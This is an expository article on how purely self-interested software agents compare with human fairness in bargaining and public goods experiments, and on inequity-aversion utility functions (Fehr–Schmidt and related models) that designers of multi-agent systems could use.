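# Self-interested agents and human fairness in negotiation, auctions and resource sharing

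## What does a self-interested agent do, and what do people do instead?

A software agent is a program that acts independently and with some flexibility to meet a goal. In a multi-agent system, several agents work together, and the people they deal with often count as agents too. Researchers have developed such systems to bid in online auctions, bargain, schedule air traffic and distribute resources inside large storage facilities. Designers have typically started from classical game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They design each agent to get as much as possible for itself, on the assumption that every other party does the same.

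People do not reliably behave like that. Experiments in behavioural economics show that they care about getting a fair share and will give up money over it. From this, de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, concluded that systems that ignore fairness may not match human expectations and may not achieve their designers' goals. The claim is cautious, and it conflates several ways an agent could fall short. Judging it requires comparing what self-interest prescribes in particular situations with what people do.

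### Payoff, utility and equilibrium

Game theorists describe an interaction as a game, which consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a rule that fixes what each player receives for every combination of actions. What a player receives in money, points or resources is its material payoff. Utility is the number that the player maximises, whatever it includes. De Jong and colleagues follow a common convention and use both terms for the same function. This is harmless for a program designed to collect points, but for people it involves an unstated assumption that they maximise only their own material payoff.

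A self-interested agent is one whose utility is its own material payoff and nothing else. An agent with social preferences also gives weight to what others receive or intend. Both can be rational in the economist's sense, which means only that they pursue their preferences consistently. For example, someone who turns down $2 because the other party would have received $8 loses material payoff, but she may still maximise her utility if she minds the unequal split more than she values the $2. Textbook economics used to assume, in addition to rationality, that people maximise their own material gains and expect others to do the same, which Henrich (2004) calls the "selfishness axiom". The experiments with people test selfishness far more than rationality.

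A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The result need not be good for the players. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 5 each, if both defect they get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (10 rather than 5, or 1 rather than 0), so the only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1, even though both would get 5 if they cooperated. Economists call this kind of situation a social dilemma.

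When players move in turn, a Nash equilibrium can include a bluff, which is a threat that a player would never want to carry out but can maintain as long as nobody tests it. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter notion that rules out such bluffs by requiring each player's strategy to be a best reply from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. The usual way to find one is to reason backwards from the last move.

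### The ultimatum game

One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. They play once, usually without knowing who the other person is.

Suppose the sum is $10, in whole dollars. A self-interested responder accepts an offer of $1 because the alternative is nothing. A self-interested proposer foresees this and offers $1. (An offer of zero can also be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, since the responder is indifferent between accepting and refusing, but most accounts set that case aside.) The smallest positive offer is only one of many Nash equilibria, though De Jong and colleagues call it "the" Nash equilibrium of the game. Suppose the responder would refuse anything under $4 and the proposer offers $4. The proposer cannot gain by changing the offer, since a lower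 one would be refused and a higher one would cost money. The responder cannot gain by being willing to accept less, since the offer would still be $4. By the same reasoning, every other split is also an equilibrium, including the even one. Subgame perfection singles out the $1 offer because refusing it once it is made would cost the responder $1, so the threat to refuse is not credible.

In the experiments, an even split by itself is compatible with Nash equilibrium between two players who care only about money, but it is not compatible with that equilibrium for a responder to turn down real money from a stranger in a game they will never play again.

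Responders do reject low offers. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 36.7% on average, and one responder rejected 1.20 marks out of 4. In *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers, covering 25 countries. The mean offer was 40.4% and the mean rejection rate was 16.2%. Most of the sums were small (the median was $10). In 64% of the results the subjects were mainly economics or business students, and 28 of the 75 results came from the United States. The analysis uses only the average from each experiment, so it does not show how offers varied within an experiment, a limit that Oosterbeek and colleagues regret.

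In their estimates, raising the offered share by one percentage point lowers the rejection rate about as much as making the whole pie 48% larger. At the average pie of about $37 and an offer of 40%, the first change gives the responder an extra 37 cents and the second an extra $7. Responders who cared only about cash would not treat those two changes alike. Rejection rates are also about 13 percentage points higher when responders have to state in advance the lowest offer they would accept than when they answer an actual offer. Acceptance thresholds collected by questionnaire to build into an agent are therefore likely to be somewhat higher than the lowest offers people would accept in practice.

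The evidence is against the idea that responders reject offers because they misunderstand the game or treat it from habit as one round in a long relationship. Oosterbeek and colleagues found no relation between experience of the game and rejection rates, although inexperienced proposers did offer more. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, add that people who have rejected a positive offer typically do not call it an error when interviewed, and say that they had aims besides money. Responders also reject less often when chance, such as a roll of the dice, has fixed the proposal, which would make no sense if they cared only about what they would receive.

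A purely self-interested proposer, by contrast, may have good reason to be generous. In industrial societies, Henrich and colleagues report, responders reject offers below 20% with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. A proposer who tries to keep 85% and is rejected half the time averages 42.5% of the total. One who offers 40%, which responders almost always accept, averages nearly 60%. University students' offers come close to maximising their income, given how other students respond. The average offer of 40% is therefore only weak evidence that proposers care about fairness themselves, and better evidence that they know responders care about it.

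### The dictator game

Experimenters removed the responder's veto to separate generosity from fear of rejection. In the resulting dictator game, one player splits a sum and the other has no say. A self-interested dictator keeps everything, and this is the only equilibrium because the other player makes no move.

Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, cite a large 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel in which dictators gave 28.3% of the sum on average. In 36% of cases they gave nothing, as the self-interested model predicts. The average offer in the ultimatum game is 40%, which suggests that people would still offer most of that amount without any threat of refusal, and that fear of refusal adds about 12 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different people in different experiments. The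 dictator average also describes few actual people, since among students the most common gift is zero and the next most common is half.

It is unclear how well these gifts measure a stable concern for others, because they change with the wording of the task and the options available. FORRT's replication database entry *Dictator games* lists a 2014 re-analysis of Engel's data by Zhang and Ortmann, who found his results robust with one important exception. Engel had reported no significant effect of letting the dictator also take money from the other player, but they found a sizeable one. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) pooled 39 experiments with 7,262 dictator decisions and found that people are more generous when the task is to take from the recipient than when it is to give. A dictator who cared only about final amounts would choose the same division either way. Most people are somewhat reluctant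 to keep everything, but a designer cannot use the 28% figure to determine how much an agent should give in a new setting.

### The public goods game, with and without punishment

Each of n players starts with an amount e and decides how much of it, c, to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r, usually 3, and divides it equally among all players whether or not they contributed. With C for the sum of all contributions, a player ends up with

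e − c + (r/n) × C

For each dollar contributed, a player gets back r/n dollars, where r is the multiplier and n is the number of players. With five players and a multiplier of 3, that is 60 cents, so a self-interested player contributes nothing, whatever the others do. If all five start with $10, each ends with $30 when everyone contributes everything and $10 when nobody contributes. If four contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free-rider ends with $34 and the others with $24 each. At this multiplier the dilemma needs at least four players, because with three a contributor would get the whole dollar back.

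People start well above the prediction. Henrich and colleagues report that students typically contribute an average of 40% to 60% of their money, again with many giving nothing and a smaller cluster giving everything. When the same group plays repeatedly, contributions fall. De Jong and colleagues attribute this to learning, because players see a few defectors do well at first and copy them, which lowers everybody's payoff. They also point out that people become less cooperative when there are defectors in the group. Someone who stops contributing because she resents carrying free-riders has not become a money-maximiser, even if she contributes the same amount as one in the last round. In either case, a self-interested agent that joins such a group late will behave much like everyone around it.

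Experimenters then added a second stage, in which players see what others contributed and can pay to fine defectors. Punishers pay a fixed amount for each defector they fine, and defectors lose a fixed amount for each player who fines them. The contributions have already been made and the game ends after the fines, so paying to punish only loses money. Self-interested players therefore never punish, and because they all foresee this, they still contribute nothing. The ultimatum game has the same structure, and the responder's threat to refuse is empty for the same reason.

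People carry out the threat, even against strangers they know they will never meet again, and cooperation rises. Researchers call this altruistic punishment because the punisher bears the cost and others benefit. Punishment also changes a selfish player's best choice. In the five-person example, free-riding brings $34 and contributing brings $30. If each of the four others is ready to impose a fine of more than $1, the fines outweigh the $4 gain from free-riding, and an agent that cares only about its own payoff does best to contribute in full.

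It is harder to explain how this kind of punishment could have become established. Someone who contributes but leaves the punishing to others does better than someone who does both. In a simple evolutionary model, these second-order free-riders therefore displace the punishers, and defectors then displace the free-riders. De Jong and colleagues describe reputation and voluntary participation as possible solutions. Whatever the explanation, many people do punish today, which is what matters in practice to a designer.

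### The traveller's dilemma

Two travellers have lost luggage, and each separately reports what it was worth, from $2 to $100. If the reports match, both receive that amount. If they differ, the traveller who gave the lower report receives that amount plus $2, and the other receives the lower amount minus $2.

If both travellers report $100, each receives $100. But a traveller who expects the other to report $100 can report $99 and receive $101. The other, foreseeing that, does better by reporting $98, and the undercutting continues down to $2, the lowest report allowed. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to report $2, which leaves each with $2.

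De Jong and colleagues write that people consistently report values close to the maximum, such as $98, and so earn $90 or more. They state this as a general pattern, without sample sizes or any measure of spread, so the exact figures deserve less trust than those for the ultimatum game. The gap between $2 and $90 is wide enough that it would still be large if those figures were somewhat off.

They offer the game as one of their leading examples of people's concern for fairness, but their argument here is weak. The best reply to a report of $98 is $97, which earns $99. Reporting $98 earns $98, and reporting the equilibrium amount of $2 earns only $4. A purely selfish player who expects others to report high amounts will therefore report a high amount too. The textbook agent does badly because it believes the other traveller has followed the chain of undercutting to the end. More accurate beliefs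 about people would fix this, even if the agent cared nothing about the other traveller's share.

### Do people everywhere play this way?

Nearly all of the early experiments used university students, who differ less between countries than people in general do. Even so, comparisons between student groups conflicted. One found higher ultimatum offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse. When Oosterbeek and colleagues grouped their 75 results by region, they found no significant differences in offers, but responders in Asia rejected more often than those in the United States, and responders in the western United States rejected less often than those in the east. Of the cultural measures they tried, including individualism, trust and income inequality, only respect for authority was clearly related to behaviour. Proposers offered less in countries where surveys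 show more of it.

For a study by Henrich and colleagues, twelve field researchers ran the games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders, slash-and-burn gardeners and settled farmers in 12 countries. The sum at stake in the ultimatum game was worth a day or two's wages. Mean offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, whale hunters in Indonesia, compared with about 44% in industrial societies. Responders' behaviour varied even more, as a selection of the groups shows.

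| Group | Mean offer | Rejections, all offers | Rejections, offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza, small camps (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 | 5 of 16 |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Hadza, big camp (Tanzania) | 40% | 5 of 26 | 4 of 5 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 | no such offers |
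| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 8 |

No society fits the self-interested model, but societies depart from it in different ways. Tsimané and Machiguenga responders accepted almost any offer, as a self-interested agent would, but their proposers offered much more than they needed to. Hadza proposers came close to the offer that maximised their income, while Hadza responders gave up money by rejecting offers. Gnau responders, like those of the neighbouring Au, rejected offers above half about as often as low ones.

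The researchers propose that people look for something in daily life that resembles the unfamiliar game. In much of New Guinea, a large unsolicited gift puts the receiver in debt and in a subordinate position, so refusing it is prudent. Hadza hunters share meat widely but reluctantly, for fear of gossip and ostracism. The Orma named the public goods game after *harambee*, the Kenyan custom of village collections for schools and roads, and contributed 58% of their money. The Machiguenga, who cooperate little beyond the family, contributed 22%.

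Two features of a society together accounted for 68% of the variance in average ultimatum offers between groups: how much its people gain from cooperating in production, and how much they rely on markets in daily life. Sex, age and relative wealth had no significant effect. The analysis had fewer than 20 data points, and the researchers ranked the societies on both features themselves, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. Whatever the explanation, offers varied so widely between societies that an agent tuned to the student average of 40% offered and 16% rejected would overpay the Machiguenga and offend some of the Hadza.

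### Do higher stakes bring people closer to self-interest?

A student who rejects $2 gives up very little, so researchers have tested whether people behave differently when more money is at stake. Their offers barely change. Larney and colleagues combined 31 studies, with 3,233 participants, that had varied the stakes using real money. Raising the stakes lowered dictator gifts slightly (d = 0.14) and left ultimatum offers almost unchanged (d = 0.02), where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations and 0.2 conventionally counts as small. Their explanation is that a proposer with more money at stake also has more to lose from a refusal. Oosterbeek and colleagues found a significant but slight decline in ultimatum offers. The offered share fell by less than six percentage points between the smallest pie in their data and the largest, which was worth 17.6% of a country's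 annual income per head.

Results differ when the money is hypothetical. When de Jong and colleagues surveyed students and staff at Maastricht University, the average offer dropped from 45% of €10 to about 25% of €100,000. Larney and colleagues excluded studies with hypothetical stakes from their analysis, arguing that risk feels different when there is nothing to lose. People may misjudge what they would do with €100,000, or the stakes in real-money experiments may never have been high enough to show the same drop.

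Few experiments could properly test whether responders refuse very low offers when a lot of money is at stake, because proposers seldom make such offers. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) used a design that nudged proposers towards low offers. They ran the experiment in villages in north-east India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about $0.41 to $410. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*, a 2015 outline of the experiment, puts the top sum at around a year's income. At that level, responders rejected one offer in 24. At the next level down, about a month's income, they still rejected more than a quarter.

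So self-interest does take over among responders, but only when the stakes are far higher than in most everyday deals. The evidence for the highest stakes consists of 24 decisions in one region. The finding for a month's income is more striking, since it shows people giving up a sum that mattered to them because they disliked the split. In the public goods game, one study that Larney and colleagues cite found that stakes changed neither cooperation nor punishment.

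All of this concerns people dealing with other people, one on one or in small groups. In competitive markets, the same people can come to accept very unequal splits, and they may not hold a machine to the standard they apply to a person.

### Three ways of falling short

De Jong and colleagues refer to human expectations and a system's goals. The four games show three separate ways of failing to meet them, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

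A self-interested agent can earn less because people reject its offers or punish it. A proposer that offers $1 out of $10 gets nothing if the responder refuses, and a free-rider can lose more in fines than it gained by holding back. In both cases the agent fails at its own goal because it wrongly predicts how people will respond. Experiments can settle whether better predictions are enough to fix this, without changing what the agent maximises.

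A self-interested agent can do well while its group earns less. In the five-player public goods game without punishment, one free-rider and four full contributors earn $130 in total, compared with $150 under full cooperation. The free-rider gets $34, more than anyone else and more than it would have earned by contributing. Better forecasting would not raise the group's total, because the agent has already found its best move. Either its utility or the rules of the game would have to change.

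People can also judge an outcome unfair when no one blocks it and no money is lost. A dictator who keeps the whole $10 earns the most possible, and the two players' total is the same as after an even split. The Indian villagers who accepted a small share of a year's income may have been in a similar position to the dictator's recipient, since their acceptance shows that they wanted the money but not what they thought of the split. A designer who wants to know about this kind of failure has to ask the recipients, because it doesn't show up in the agent's earnings or the group's total.

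## How can fairness be written as a utility function?

A designer who wants an agent to predict when people will refuse an offer, or to care about other people's shares, needs a formula that assigns a number to each division of money. The most widely used one comes from a 1999 paper by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. They wanted to explain why people act selfishly in some experiments, such as competitive markets and the final rounds of public goods games, but fairly in others, such as two-person bargaining. They assumed that some people are purely selfish and others dislike inequality to varying degrees, and showed that the rules of a game determine which group shapes the result.

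### The Fehr–Schmidt function

In a group of n people, the utility of person i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ / (n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ / (n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is the person's own material payoff, which is all a self-interested agent counts. The sum after α adds up how far the person is behind everyone who has more, and the sum after β adds up how far the person is ahead of everyone who has less. Dividing by n − 1 averages these totals over the other people, so the penalties do not grow just because the group is larger. With two people, one receiving x and the other y, the first person's utility is x − α(y − x) if they are behind and x − β(x − y) if they are ahead.

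The weight α measures aversion to disadvantageous inequality, which economists often call envy, and β measures aversion to advantageous inequality, often called guilt. If both are zero, the agent is purely self-interested. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, because earlier experiments suggested that people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assumed that β lies between 0 and 1. Someone with a β above 1 who was ahead would destroy $1 of her own money, because narrowing the gap by $1 would spare her more than $1 of discomfort. Giving that dollar to the other person narrows the gap by $2, so anyone with a β above 0.5 would rather give it away than keep it.

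The same formula can describe other kinds of people if α or β is negative. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) lists several combinations. A person with a positive α and a negative β is spiteful and would rather others received less. Someone with a negative α and a positive β is glad when others receive more, whether she is ahead of them or behind.

The two-person version is equivalent to (1 − w)x + wy, where w is the weight on the other person's payoff. This weight is β when one is ahead and −α when one is behind. An inequity-averse agent therefore wants a poorer party to gain and a richer party to lose. If the weight is large enough, it will give up some of its own payoff for either result, which is why it sometimes refuses money.

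### What the responder refuses and what the proposer offers

Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game offers an amount s, less than half of a sum R. A responder who accepts gets s and is behind by R − 2s, so her utility is s − α(R − 2s). If she refuses, both get nothing, there is no gap, and her utility is zero. She therefore accepts when

s − α(R − 2s) ≥ 0

s(1 + 2α) ≥ αR

s ≥ [α / (1 + 2α)] × R

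A self-interested responder, with α = 0, accepts anything. As α grows, the threshold rises towards half of the sum but never reaches it.

With €10 and α = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6/2.2 of the sum, or about €2.73. An offer of €2 gives the responder a utility of 2 − 0.6 × 6 = −1.6, so she refuses it. An offer of €3 gives her 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6, so she accepts.

The proposer keeps 10 − s and is ahead by 10 − 2s. If the responder accepts, the proposer's utility is

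10 − s − β(10 − 2s) = 10(1 − β) − (1 − 2β)s

If β is below 0.5, the proposer's utility falls as the offer rises, so the proposer offers the least that the responder will accept, about €2.73. If β is above 0.5, the proposer's utility rises with the offer up to the even split, so the proposer offers €5. An even split gives the proposer a utility of 5 whatever the value of β, while offering €2.73 gives 5.91 when β = 0.3 and 4.55 when β = 0.6. No value of β leads to an offer above €5, because the proposer would then give up more money and end up with less than the responder.

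All of this assumes that the proposer knows the responder's α. A proposer who meets a stranger has to guess from how α varies between people. Fehr and Schmidt suggested a distribution that fitted earlier ultimatum experiments. In this distribution, 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. The corresponding thresholds are 0%, 25%, 33% and 44% of the sum. A self-interested proposer therefore offers a third, which 90% of responders accept, and keeps 60% of the sum on average. Offering 25% would lower the average to 45%, because only 60% accept, and offering 44% would lower it to 56%, even though everyone accepts.

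In the 1999 distribution, β is 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30% and 0.6 for the remaining 40%. Proposers with a β of 0.25 do slightly better by offering 44%, and those with 0.6 offer half. The average offer is 43%, close to the 40% that Oosterbeek and colleagues found. But responders would refuse only about 3% of offers, compared with 16% in the experiments. Real proposers don't know the thresholds this precisely, and real responders may apply them less consistently.

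The penalties are linear, so each extra dollar of inequality lowers utility as much as the last. A dictator with this utility therefore gives nothing if β is below 0.5 and half if it is above. Those are the two most common gifts among students, but many people give something in between. Some researchers add squared terms to allow for this, which gives them more parameters to estimate.

The threshold also extends to larger groups. De Jong and colleagues consider a game in which n players take portions of a sum one after another, the last player gets what is left, and any player can veto the result. The player with the smallest portion accepts if it is at least α/(αn + n − 1) of the sum. With three players and α = 0.6, that is about 16%, or slightly less than half of an equal share.

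Competition can make even strong inequity aversion irrelevant. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, describe a market in which several proposers make offers to one responder, who can accept only the highest. Their model predicts that the responder gets the entire sum. A proposer who offers less cannot make the outcome more equal, because the responder will take a rival's higher offer. By outbidding the rival, the proposer at least gets the deal. An experiment in four countries found this result, while ultimatum games in the same countries ended in fairly even splits. Designers therefore cannot assume that people who accept very unequal terms in a market would accept them from a single counterpart.

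### Shares, total welfare and the worst-off

Fehr and Schmidt's function compares a person with each other member of the group. In a model published in 2000, Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels assumed that people compare their own share of the total with an equal share. Suppose three people divide $30. Someone who receives $10 has exactly a third, so in Bolton and Ockenfels' model she does not mind whether the others get $10 each or one gets $20 and the other nothing. In the Fehr–Schmidt function she prefers the equal split, because the unequal one puts her behind one person and ahead of the other. The two models make the same kind of prediction for two people, so experiments need larger groups to tell them apart in this way.

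Both models also have trouble with people who accept inequality because it makes someone better off. Suppose a person will receive $5 either way and can choose whether someone else gets $5 or $9. Anyone with a positive α chooses $5, because the extra $4 only puts her behind. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin found in 2002 that many people choose differently. They proposed a utility function that combines a person's own payoff with the lowest payoff in the group and the group's total:

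U = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff]

The weight λ sets how much the person cares about the group, and δ sets how much of that concern goes to the worst-off. With λ = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, the choice of $5 each has a utility of 6, and the choice of $5 and $9 has a utility of 6.8. De Jong and colleagues accept that in many experiments people care more about raising total welfare than about reducing differences.

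However, this function alone cannot explain why anyone rejects an ultimatum offer, because refusal lowers the responder's payoff, the lowest payoff and the total. Charness and Rabin's full model therefore includes reciprocity, meaning that people withdraw their concern from someone who has behaved badly. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) note in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* that reciprocity can explain why some people cooperate readily but punish those who don't. A designer needs both the function and reciprocity to build an agent that accepts inequality when it benefits the group but resists exploitation.

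### Intentions

The Fehr–Schmidt function assigns a utility of 2 − 6α to receiving $2 when the proposer keeps $8. Anyone with an α above one third therefore refuses that offer, regardless of what other offers the proposer could have made.

Human responders take into account what else the proposer could have offered. De Jong and colleagues describe an experiment, reported by Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher, in which the proposer could give away only 20% or 80% of the sum. Responders rejected the 20% offer much less often than when the proposer could choose freely. The only alternative was to give away most of the money, so the low offer was weaker evidence of greed. De Jong and colleagues do not give the rejection rates, but any clear difference is a problem for models based only on payoffs, because the payoffs from a 20% offer were the same in both cases.

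Rabin published a model of fair intentions for two players in 1993, and Falk and Fischbacher published another in 2006. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, a player's utility is her material payoff plus a weight times the other player's kindness times the effect of her response on that player. Kindness is negative if the other player has treated her badly, and the effect is negative if her response does harm. The product of two negatives is positive, so harming someone who has been unkind raises her utility.

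An agent can calculate inequality from two payoffs, but to judge kindness it also has to know which options the other party had and what that party believed. In *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game*, Chhabra, Deshmukh and colleagues (2024) explain that models that account for kindness use both the consequences of an action and the intentions behind it, so they include first-order beliefs, about what the other player will do, and second-order beliefs, about what the other player expects. A proposer who offers $2 believing the responder will gladly accept has different intentions from one who expects her to be insulted.

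A simpler approach is to let past treatment change the weight w on the other person's payoff. Nunnari and Pozzi describe such models, inspired by Fehr and Schmidt and by Charness and Rabin. The weight starts at one value when the person is ahead and another when she is behind. It then goes up if the other party has been kind and down if they have been unkind. The agent still needs a rule for what counts as kind, but it does not have to model beliefs about beliefs.

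### Unequal needs and claims

Each function so far either treats an equal split as the reference point or values everyone's money equally. These functions fit poorly when people have different needs or claims. For example, customers who pay for priority mail expect faster delivery, and those who pay the normal rate can accept that. De Jong, Tuyls and colleagues (2008) proposed "priority awareness" as a motive for fairness alongside inequity aversion and reciprocity.

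While developing a robotic system to fetch goods in storage facilities, de Jong and colleagues asked 50 students and faculty members where a robot should wait in a shop with items at two points, A and B. A customer had a 60% chance of wanting the item at A and a 40% chance of wanting the one at B, and respondents had to place the robot so that "all customers will be satisfied". Waiting at A minimises the average delay, but only 5 people chose that kind of solution. The other 45 put the robot somewhere between A and the middle. As the researchers raised the probability for A, people moved the robot closer to A, but they put it there only when the probability was very high.

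This choice increases the average delay only slightly. Suppose A and B are two units apart and the customers wait halfway between them. If the robot waits at A, customers for A wait 1 unit, customers for B wait 3, and the average is 1.8. If it waits 0.6 units from A, which was the most frequent choice, the delays are 1.6 and 2.4 and the average is 1.92. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 2 units to 0.8, and the average delay increases by about 7%.

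To model such judgements, de Jong and colleagues give each person i a priority pᵢ, and a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for how much that priority matters. (This weight is separate from the weight on another person's payoff.) They then replace the actual payoff with a perceived payoff:

perceived payoff = (wᵢ / pᵢ) × xᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) × xᵢ

The Fehr–Schmidt function uses the perceived payoffs instead of the real ones. Someone with a high priority perceives her payoff as smaller than it is, so she must receive more before others feel behind her. If two people have priorities of 1 and 2, and both weights are 1, the split seems equal when the second person gets twice as much.

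For the robot, the researchers used the two probabilities as priorities and subtracted each group's delay from 4 to get its payoff. The formula puts the robot 0.6 units from A with full weight on priorities and in the middle with no weight on them. Most respondents chose a position between 0.6 and 0.8. But the exact match depends on the number 4, because subtracting the delays from 5 moves the predicted position to 0.4. The survey gives good evidence that people want a compromise, but much weaker evidence for this formula. Its request to satisfy everyone also encouraged respondents to compromise.

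De Jong and colleagues ran a Maastricht survey of hypothetical ultimatum offers, which drew 160 usable replies. They also told respondents that the other player was ten times richer or poorer than they were.

| The other player is | Average offer from €10 | Average offer from €100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times richer | about 30% | about 15% |
| Equally wealthy | 45% | about 25% |
| Ten times poorer | about 65% | about 45% |

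The Fehr–Schmidt function cannot explain offers above half, since such offers reduce the proposer's payoff and put the proposer behind. The priority formula can explain them, because a 20–80 split seems equal if the proposer has a priority of 1, the other player has a priority of 4 and both give full weight to priorities. Respondents also said they would accept the offers they made, so people who offered a richer player less were willing to receive less from someone poorer.

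To use the formula in practice, someone has to set the priorities. De Jong and colleagues assume that the priorities are true and that everyone knows them, so no one can exaggerate their need. The result also depends on the scale of the priorities, not just their ratio. If both weights are 0.5, priorities of 1 and 2 imply that the second person should get 1.33 times as much as the first, while priorities of 0.5 and 1 imply 1.5 times as much.

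A utility function that uses one number per person also leaves out how the inequality came about. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews evidence on how merit, luck and equality of opportunity affect what people want others to have, and on people's wish to look good to themselves and to others. An agent that divides a bonus between two workers may need to know what each did to earn it, as well as how much each needs it.

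### How large are α and β?

Nunnari and Pozzi collected 289 estimates of α or β from 40 articles published between 1999 and 2022. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates, they put the average α at 0.467 (with a 95% probability that it lies between 0.302 and 0.642) and the average β at 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396). In the ultimatum game, someone with an α of 0.467 refuses offers below about 24% of the sum, and the range for α gives thresholds of 19% to 28%.

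The estimates vary widely around these averages. Of 145 estimates of α, 57 were zero or negative, which would mean that people do not mind being behind or even like it when a richer person gains. Of 144 estimates of β, 21 were zero or negative. In 83 of the 140 cases with both values, α was no larger than β, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. The two values were not correlated. Most of these estimates are averages for groups, so the proportions do not show how many individuals hold each preference. Fehr and Charness nevertheless conclude from their wider review that purely self-interested people are a minority.

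Much of the variation depends on how researchers measured the parameters. α averaged 0.63 before weighting when the other player's actions could affect the result, as in the ultimatum game, and 0.12 when people simply chose between fixed divisions of money. With these values, the lowest offers responders would accept in the ultimatum game are about 28% and 10% of the sum, respectively. A designer who measured α with a menu of divisions could therefore wrongly expect responders to accept very low offers. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that α in games reflects reciprocity as well as a dislike of inequality, which fits the evidence on intentions. β shows the opposite pattern, averaging 0.11 in games and 0.31 in simple choices. They suggest that people feel more uneasy about being ahead when the outcome is entirely their own doing.

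Most of the studies used college students. Nunnari and Pozzi found some signs of selective publication but no compelling evidence of it. After correcting for it, they estimate averages of 0.340 for α (how much people mind being behind) and 0.400 for β (how much they mind being ahead). Both are still clearly above zero, but β is now larger than α. The evidence that people mind both is therefore stronger than the evidence for the usual claim that they mind being behind more.

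### Does the function predict what individuals do?

Most tests of the model compare different groups of people playing different games. Blanco and colleagues instead had the same people play four games at a British university and withheld the results until the end. They excluded 11 of the 72 participants because their choices gave no clear value for α or β, leaving 61.

They calculated each person's α by inverting the threshold formula. If the sum is £20 and someone is indifferent between accepting and refusing an offer of s, then α = s / (20 − 2s). To find β, they asked people to choose between two options: £20 for themselves and nothing for another person, or the same amount for both, which varied from £0 to £20 each. Someone who is indifferent between £20 for herself alone and £11 each has a β of 1 − 11/20, or 0.45.

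The values for α had almost the same distribution as Fehr and Schmidt had suggested in 1999, but 56% of people had a β of 0.5 or above, instead of the assumed 40%. Again α and β were uncorrelated, and 23 of the 61 people had an α smaller than their β.

Blanco and colleagues then used the values to predict other decisions. In their prisoner's dilemma, one player moved first and the other responded. Mutual cooperation paid £14 each, mutual defection paid £10 each, and a lone defector got £17 while the other got £7. A player who responds to cooperation by defecting gains £3 but ends up £10 ahead, which is worth it only if β is below 0.3. The same cut-off applies in their two-person public goods game. Each pound contributed returned 70p to each player, so holding back a pound gains 30p and puts the player ahead by an extra pound.

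| Decision | Who should make it | Predicted number | Actual number | Among those predicted | Among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect after the other has cooperated | β below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

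For the first three decisions, the predicted and actual numbers do not differ significantly, but the model predicts individuals' choices poorly. Most people who were predicted to contribute nothing contributed something, and those with a low α were no more likely to cooperate first. Some of these predictions also depend on what players believe about others. The 0.52 cut-off, for instance, assumes that they know how β varies in the group. For the last decision, the model greatly underestimates the number of defectors, but people with a low β did defect more often, although the difference was only marginally significant.

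People showed some consistency across games. Those who answered cooperation with cooperation also tended to make higher ultimatum offers and contribute more to the public good. About a third either cooperated throughout or consistently refused to. Blanco and colleagues conclude that the function reflects different motives in different games, and that someone who feels one motive strongly need not feel the others strongly. They expect values estimated from one game to predict behaviour only in games where the same motives dominate.

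An earlier experiment that de Jong and colleagues describe gave the model somewhat more support. Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues measured people's α and β, then had them play public goods games in inequity-averse, selfish or mixed pairs. The model had some explanatory power, especially for the inequity-averse pairs, and β seemed to matter most. The function may therefore give useful forecasts to an agent that deals with large numbers of strangers, but an agent negotiating with one particular person should not rely on an α measured in a different kind of task.

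### The dispute over the model's fit

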